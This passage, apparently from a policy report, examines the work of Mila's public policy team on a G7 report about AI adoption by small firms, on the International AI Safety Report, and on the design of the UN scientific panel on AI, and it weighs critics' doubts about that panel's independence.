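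CEIMIA was the lead organiser of the centres' annual workshop in May 2026, which brought 75 government representatives and experts to Brazil. They discussed AI literacy, control over data, international cooperation, and cultural and linguistic diversity in models. CEIMIA's director said in the centre's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) that it would align its future work with Canada's new AI strategy. A nationally funded centre's international projects are likely to follow its government's priorities to some extent.

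### The G7 report on small firms

Canada made AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms a priority of its 2025 G7 presidency. With federal support, Mila, Amii and Vector contributed the report *Artificial intelligence adoption by small- and medium-sized enterprises* (Guerrero, 2025). Its contributors included Jahn, Sally Guy and Henri Vilandré from Mila's policy team. The report reviews existing surveys and draws on interviews with five experts, as well as case studies from G7 ministries and the institutes' own work with companies.

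The report finds that smaller firms generally use AI less. In Germany, 16.9% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used it in 2024, compared with 28.2% of those with 50 to 249. In Italy, the figures were 6.9% and 14.7%. The main barriers are cost, a shortage of skills, poor data and doubt about whether AI is relevant to the business. Most small firms start with ready-made tools, so they need staff who understand both the tools and the company's work more than they need researchers.

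Guerrero acknowledges that comparisons between countries are not very reliable. Two British surveys a year apart put AI adoption among firms with 10 to 49 employees at 8% and 23%. The numbers were also going out of date quickly. OECD data in ISED's *The SME AI adoption blueprint* show British adoption rising from 9.9% in 2023 to 20.5% in 2025.

The institutes also had an interest in the report's conclusion that small firms will continue to need tailored support, because they had supported more than 2,150 companies since 2021, mostly through training. They chose the Canadian case studies to showcase their own programmes, so the studies are useful examples of what can work but poor evidence of how often it does.

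Unlike the equality report, this one was clearly used in a G7 document. G7's *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) uses its figures on adoption by firm size and names the three institutes, whose contribution the ministers welcomed. The material that can be traced to the report is mostly data that the institutes had collected from other surveys. The ministers also recommended phased introductions of AI and help from trusted intermediaries, as the institutes had, but they had a separate OECD discussion paper, *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises*, and advice from the G7 countries to draw on. The policy team and its partners supplied part of the evidence for a policy that Canada had already chosen to pursue.

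## Scientific assessments for the AI summits and the United Nations

The International AI Safety Report gives governments evidence and leaves the choice of policy to them. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Prud'homme is one of the Mila staff who help organise it. The policy team became involved earlier in the process at the United Nations, while diplomats were still deciding how a scientific panel on AI should work.

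### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Prud'homme said in a September 2025 talk that the governments at Bletchley Park had asked the report's writers in November 2023 to answer three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques can reduce those risks. IVADO's *Shaping the Future of AI Regulation* (2025) summarises the talk. Seventy-five experts contributed to an interim version of the report, which came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l'IA avancée*.

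The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one person to an advisory panel, according to the report's abstract on Mila's *Benjamin Prud'Homme* page, so about two-thirds of the 96 contributors were not nominated this way. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) overstates the governments' part by describing all 96 as "nominated by 30 countries, the UN, EU, and OECD".

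In October 2025 the team added a shorter "Key Update", because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up. The second full edition was ready in February 2026, in time for the India summit.

The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), left these out to concentrate on risks that arise with the most capable systems, partly to complement the new UN panel's work. This is a sensible division of labour, but it moved the report away from some of the policy team's concerns, such as discrimination, the subject of the team's large GPAI project. In his September 2025 talk, Prud'homme had also pointed out that for many people in the Global South, access and inequality matter more than the issues around large language models.

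### Who writes, who advises and who decides

More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Bengio led them, with two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then went to the advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The 18 companies listed as industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio had final responsibility.

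Governments choose some of the people who comment on the draft, but they can't veto a sentence. Canada's nominee for the first edition, for example, was Mona Nemer, the federal government's chief science adviser (Bengio, 2025, *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA*). By contrast, at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

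The AI report's method is faster and lets the writers keep a finding that a government dislikes, but it also means that no government has agreed to anything in the report. A disclaimer in the second edition states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even those of Bengio.

### What Mila's staff did

Of the 14 members of the second edition's secretariat, nine worked for the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, and five worked for Mila: Prud'homme, Jonathan Barry, Cassidy MacNeil, Marc-Antoine Guérard and Claire Latendresse. The contributor list does not show which institution did which tasks. The British side seems to have been the senior partner, since the Crown owns the copyright, enquiries go to the UK's science and technology ministry, and Prud'homme described the UK as the secretariat's host.

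Barry and Prud'homme also contributed to the first edition and the October update. MacNeil runs operations in Bengio's office. Her full title, in Mila's *Cassidy MacNeil*, ends with "Public Policy and Global Affairs", the name Prud'homme's department was using by 2026. At least part of Bengio's office therefore seems to belong to the policy team's department, which makes it hard to separate the team's work on the report from its support for Bengio.

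Two other people from Mila, neither of them in the secretariat, worked on the scientific content. Sören Mindermann was scientific adviser to the chair from February to July 2025, while the team planned the second edition, and then a consultant on that edition. Shalaleh Rismani, who has examined nearly 800 ways of measuring the ethical and social effects of AI with colleagues at Mila and McGill, was one of four core writers.

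All this work happened before the summits, and the contributor lists don't show who travelled to them. In New Delhi, Bengio discussed the report on 20 February 2026 with Singapore's digital minister, the head of the UK institute and two of the report's senior advisers, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). He also spoke about the UN panel alongside UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a session covered by Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*. Nobody from the policy team is listed as a speaker at the session on the report. The team's clearest contribution to the Paris and New Delhi summits is its secretariat work. The evidence that it contributed to the Seoul summit is weaker, because Prud'homme's biography of October 2024 mentions his work on the report but not when he started.

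Researchers as well as ministers have used the report. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from the April 2025 conference that Prud'homme attended, builds on the report. It divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release.

### The team's advice on a UN panel

On 22 September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which member states committed to creating an independent scientific panel on AI. On the same day, after a meeting at UN headquarters, 21 researchers and policy experts signed the Manhattan Declaration, a set of ten principles that Bengio co-sponsored with the American social scientist Alondra Nelson. The signatories called for international research on AI's risks and offered the UN their scientific expertise. Prud'homme signed the declaration, according to Mila (2024).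 The two co-chairs of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which had just recommended an independent scientific panel, also signed.

The policy team then worked on the panel's design. In January 2025 Mila held a roundtable with outside experts, and in March it published a policy paper with recommendations. According to Mila, the paper covered governance structures that protect scientific rigour, ways to make the science more relevant to policymakers, and "moderating industry participation".

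The team's paper was too late for the UN's formal call for written submissions but early enough for a diplomat to use. The UN had stopped taking submissions on 21 February and issued an outline of the panel, the "elements paper", on 28 February, according to the calendar in its *AI Panel and Dialogue*. By 11 March, a banner on Mila's website was advertising the paper, as seen on Mila's profile page *Bonaventure Dossou*. Governments held another consultation on 14 March, and the first draft of a resolution, the "zero draft", came out on 19 March. The January roundtable took place before all of these dates and in the same month as the first consultation with governments, which was on 17 January.

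### What the negotiators adopted

Mila's summaries describe the paper's aims but not its detailed proposals, so comparing them with the UN texts can only show whether the negotiators accepted the same aims.

They broadly accepted scientific rigour, but the outline already included it. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed independent experts, chosen for scientific merit through an open process overseen by a selection committee. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has no selection committee. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them to serve in their personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join.

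The resolution also includes relevance to policymakers, in the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel presents its yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new annual meeting of governments and other groups, and its co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The negotiators dropped the elements paper's proposal that the panel scan for new developments and issue early warnings, which would have helped ministries in a fast-moving field. The panel can still write thematic briefs when it sees a need.

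Many others besides Mila wanted a link to policymakers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis had recommended involving policymakers as the IPCC does. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) went much further, proposing a council of 40 member states that could amend the experts' annual report by a two-thirds vote. The resolution has no such council, so on this point the negotiators protected the scientists better than the Oxford proposal would have.

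The third aim, moderating industry's role, had the most mixed result. The elements paper called for impartial experts but had no rule on conflicts of interest. The zero draft, three weeks later, required experts to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their independence. Mila's paper appeared during those three weeks, the closest match in time between the team's advice and a change in the text. The timing is weak evidence of influence because the Global Digital Justice Forum, for example, also asked for strict conflict-of-interest rules, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*.

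The resolution kept disclosure but put no limit on the number of members from industry. Morse and colleagues wanted to bar people with current ties to industry or government from the main expert committee. Companies would have had a separate advisory council, and each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties. Under the resolution, companies can help pay for the panel if their contributions are public. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists the private sector among the members' backgrounds.

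The Oxford proposal is also the best evidence that the policy team took part in the wider discussion, because Morse and colleagues thank Anna Jahn for her feedback. Her feedback also means that Mila and Oxford may not have reached their shared views independently.

According to IVADO, Catherine Régis still saw gaps in the resolution a month after the Assembly adopted it. They concerned the criteria for expertise, how conflicts of interest are managed, how companies and civil society are consulted, and the panel's relationship with politicians. These gaps include all three of the paper's concerns in some form. Régis also regretted that the resolution excludes military AI.

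### The panel and its first report

The panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 (Oweke, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

They released a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa told reporters that the members, from 37 countries, had written it in about a month and a half. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, human rights and child safety, according to the UN (2026). The panel plans to release its first comprehensive report in 2027.

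The report was ready for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Under the resolution, the two co-chairs of each Dialogue write a summary. The Geneva meeting was not designed to produce an agreement, and only the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities.

Mila has no seat on the panel, since members don't represent their employers. In its account of the launch, Mila credits "several members of the Mila community" with contributing to the report but names only Bengio, so whether the policy team helped is unclear. Prud'homme's UN appointment is to a separate consultative network of AI experts.

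### Has the panel shown that it is independent?

The policy team has also worked with people who later criticized the panel. At the UN's 2025 Internet Governance Forum, Isadora Hellegren co-moderated a session on research for AI policy with Tatjana Titareva of the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University, according to Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Virginia Dignum, who leads the lab, was one of the speakers.

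A year later, Titareva, Dignum and three colleagues published a critique of the preliminary report, a week after it came out. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel asks readers to trust it without giving them the means to check whether they should. The paper does not accuse anyone of misconduct.

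Funding is one of their main concerns. The panel names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. But it does not publish the amounts, the conditions or any declarations of members' interests. Part of the reason is that the resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and to keep the information up to date, but does not require anyone to publish it. The UN's list of members does give affiliations, such as Bengio's role as co-president of LawZero, but an affiliation reveals much less than a full declaration would. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

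They also object to how the panel handles disagreement. Its mandate includes documenting where scientists differ, but in their view the report presents a consensus, with only a note that "no member endorses every point". Ressa described the text to reporters as "the minimum we all agree on". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and readers can't tell which findings the members disputed.

A third objection is that the panel relies on company benchmark results for its claims about what AI systems can do, even though it warns that companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. This is partly unavoidable, because companies often have the only data on their newest models, but the panel could still explain how it accounts for the results coming from the companies themselves.

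The critique is less convincing on the panel's independence from governments. Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether states could filter the panel's reports, as they do with the IPCC's summary, but the resolution contains no step at which governments approve the text. Governments do have power over the panel through the Assembly, which appoints its members and can decide, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, whether the panel continues. The secretariat is also in a UN office with its own policy agenda, and the critics want a firewall between the two.

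Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report gives so much space to the most advanced systems and catastrophic risk, which they connect to the research interests of some prominent members. They argue that it gives much less attention to existing harms and inequalities, and to rules already in operation, including the UNESCO Recommendation. The panel did not ignore these harms, since the contents list of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) includes a main finding on human rights and a chapter on culture, autonomy and child safety. But the members have not explained how they chose or ranked their topics. Publishing their method would do more than a longer chapter to address the suspicion that some members' research interests shaped the selection.

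Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the article discloses. *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) had already offered the UN ideas for the panel's design. The critics want the panel to work, and most of their proposals, such as published declarations and a conflict-of-interest committee, would not need a new resolution.

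### Why the panel makes no recommendations

At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before their release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role. The resolution leaves little room for them, but he also argued that if the panel recommended policies, its work would become "very politicized" and this would "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to the UN transcript of the briefing. Ressa admitted that the answer might sound like a cop-out, but said that a report without prescriptions is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

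This argument is strongest for a body that needs 40 people from very different countries to agree. It is weaker as a claim that the panel can avoid politics altogether because, as the Umeå researchers point out, choosing which risks to put first is also a judgement.

In New Delhi that February, Bengio had suggested a middle course for the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists could set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each without choosing between them. The UN panel could probably do the same and still be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".
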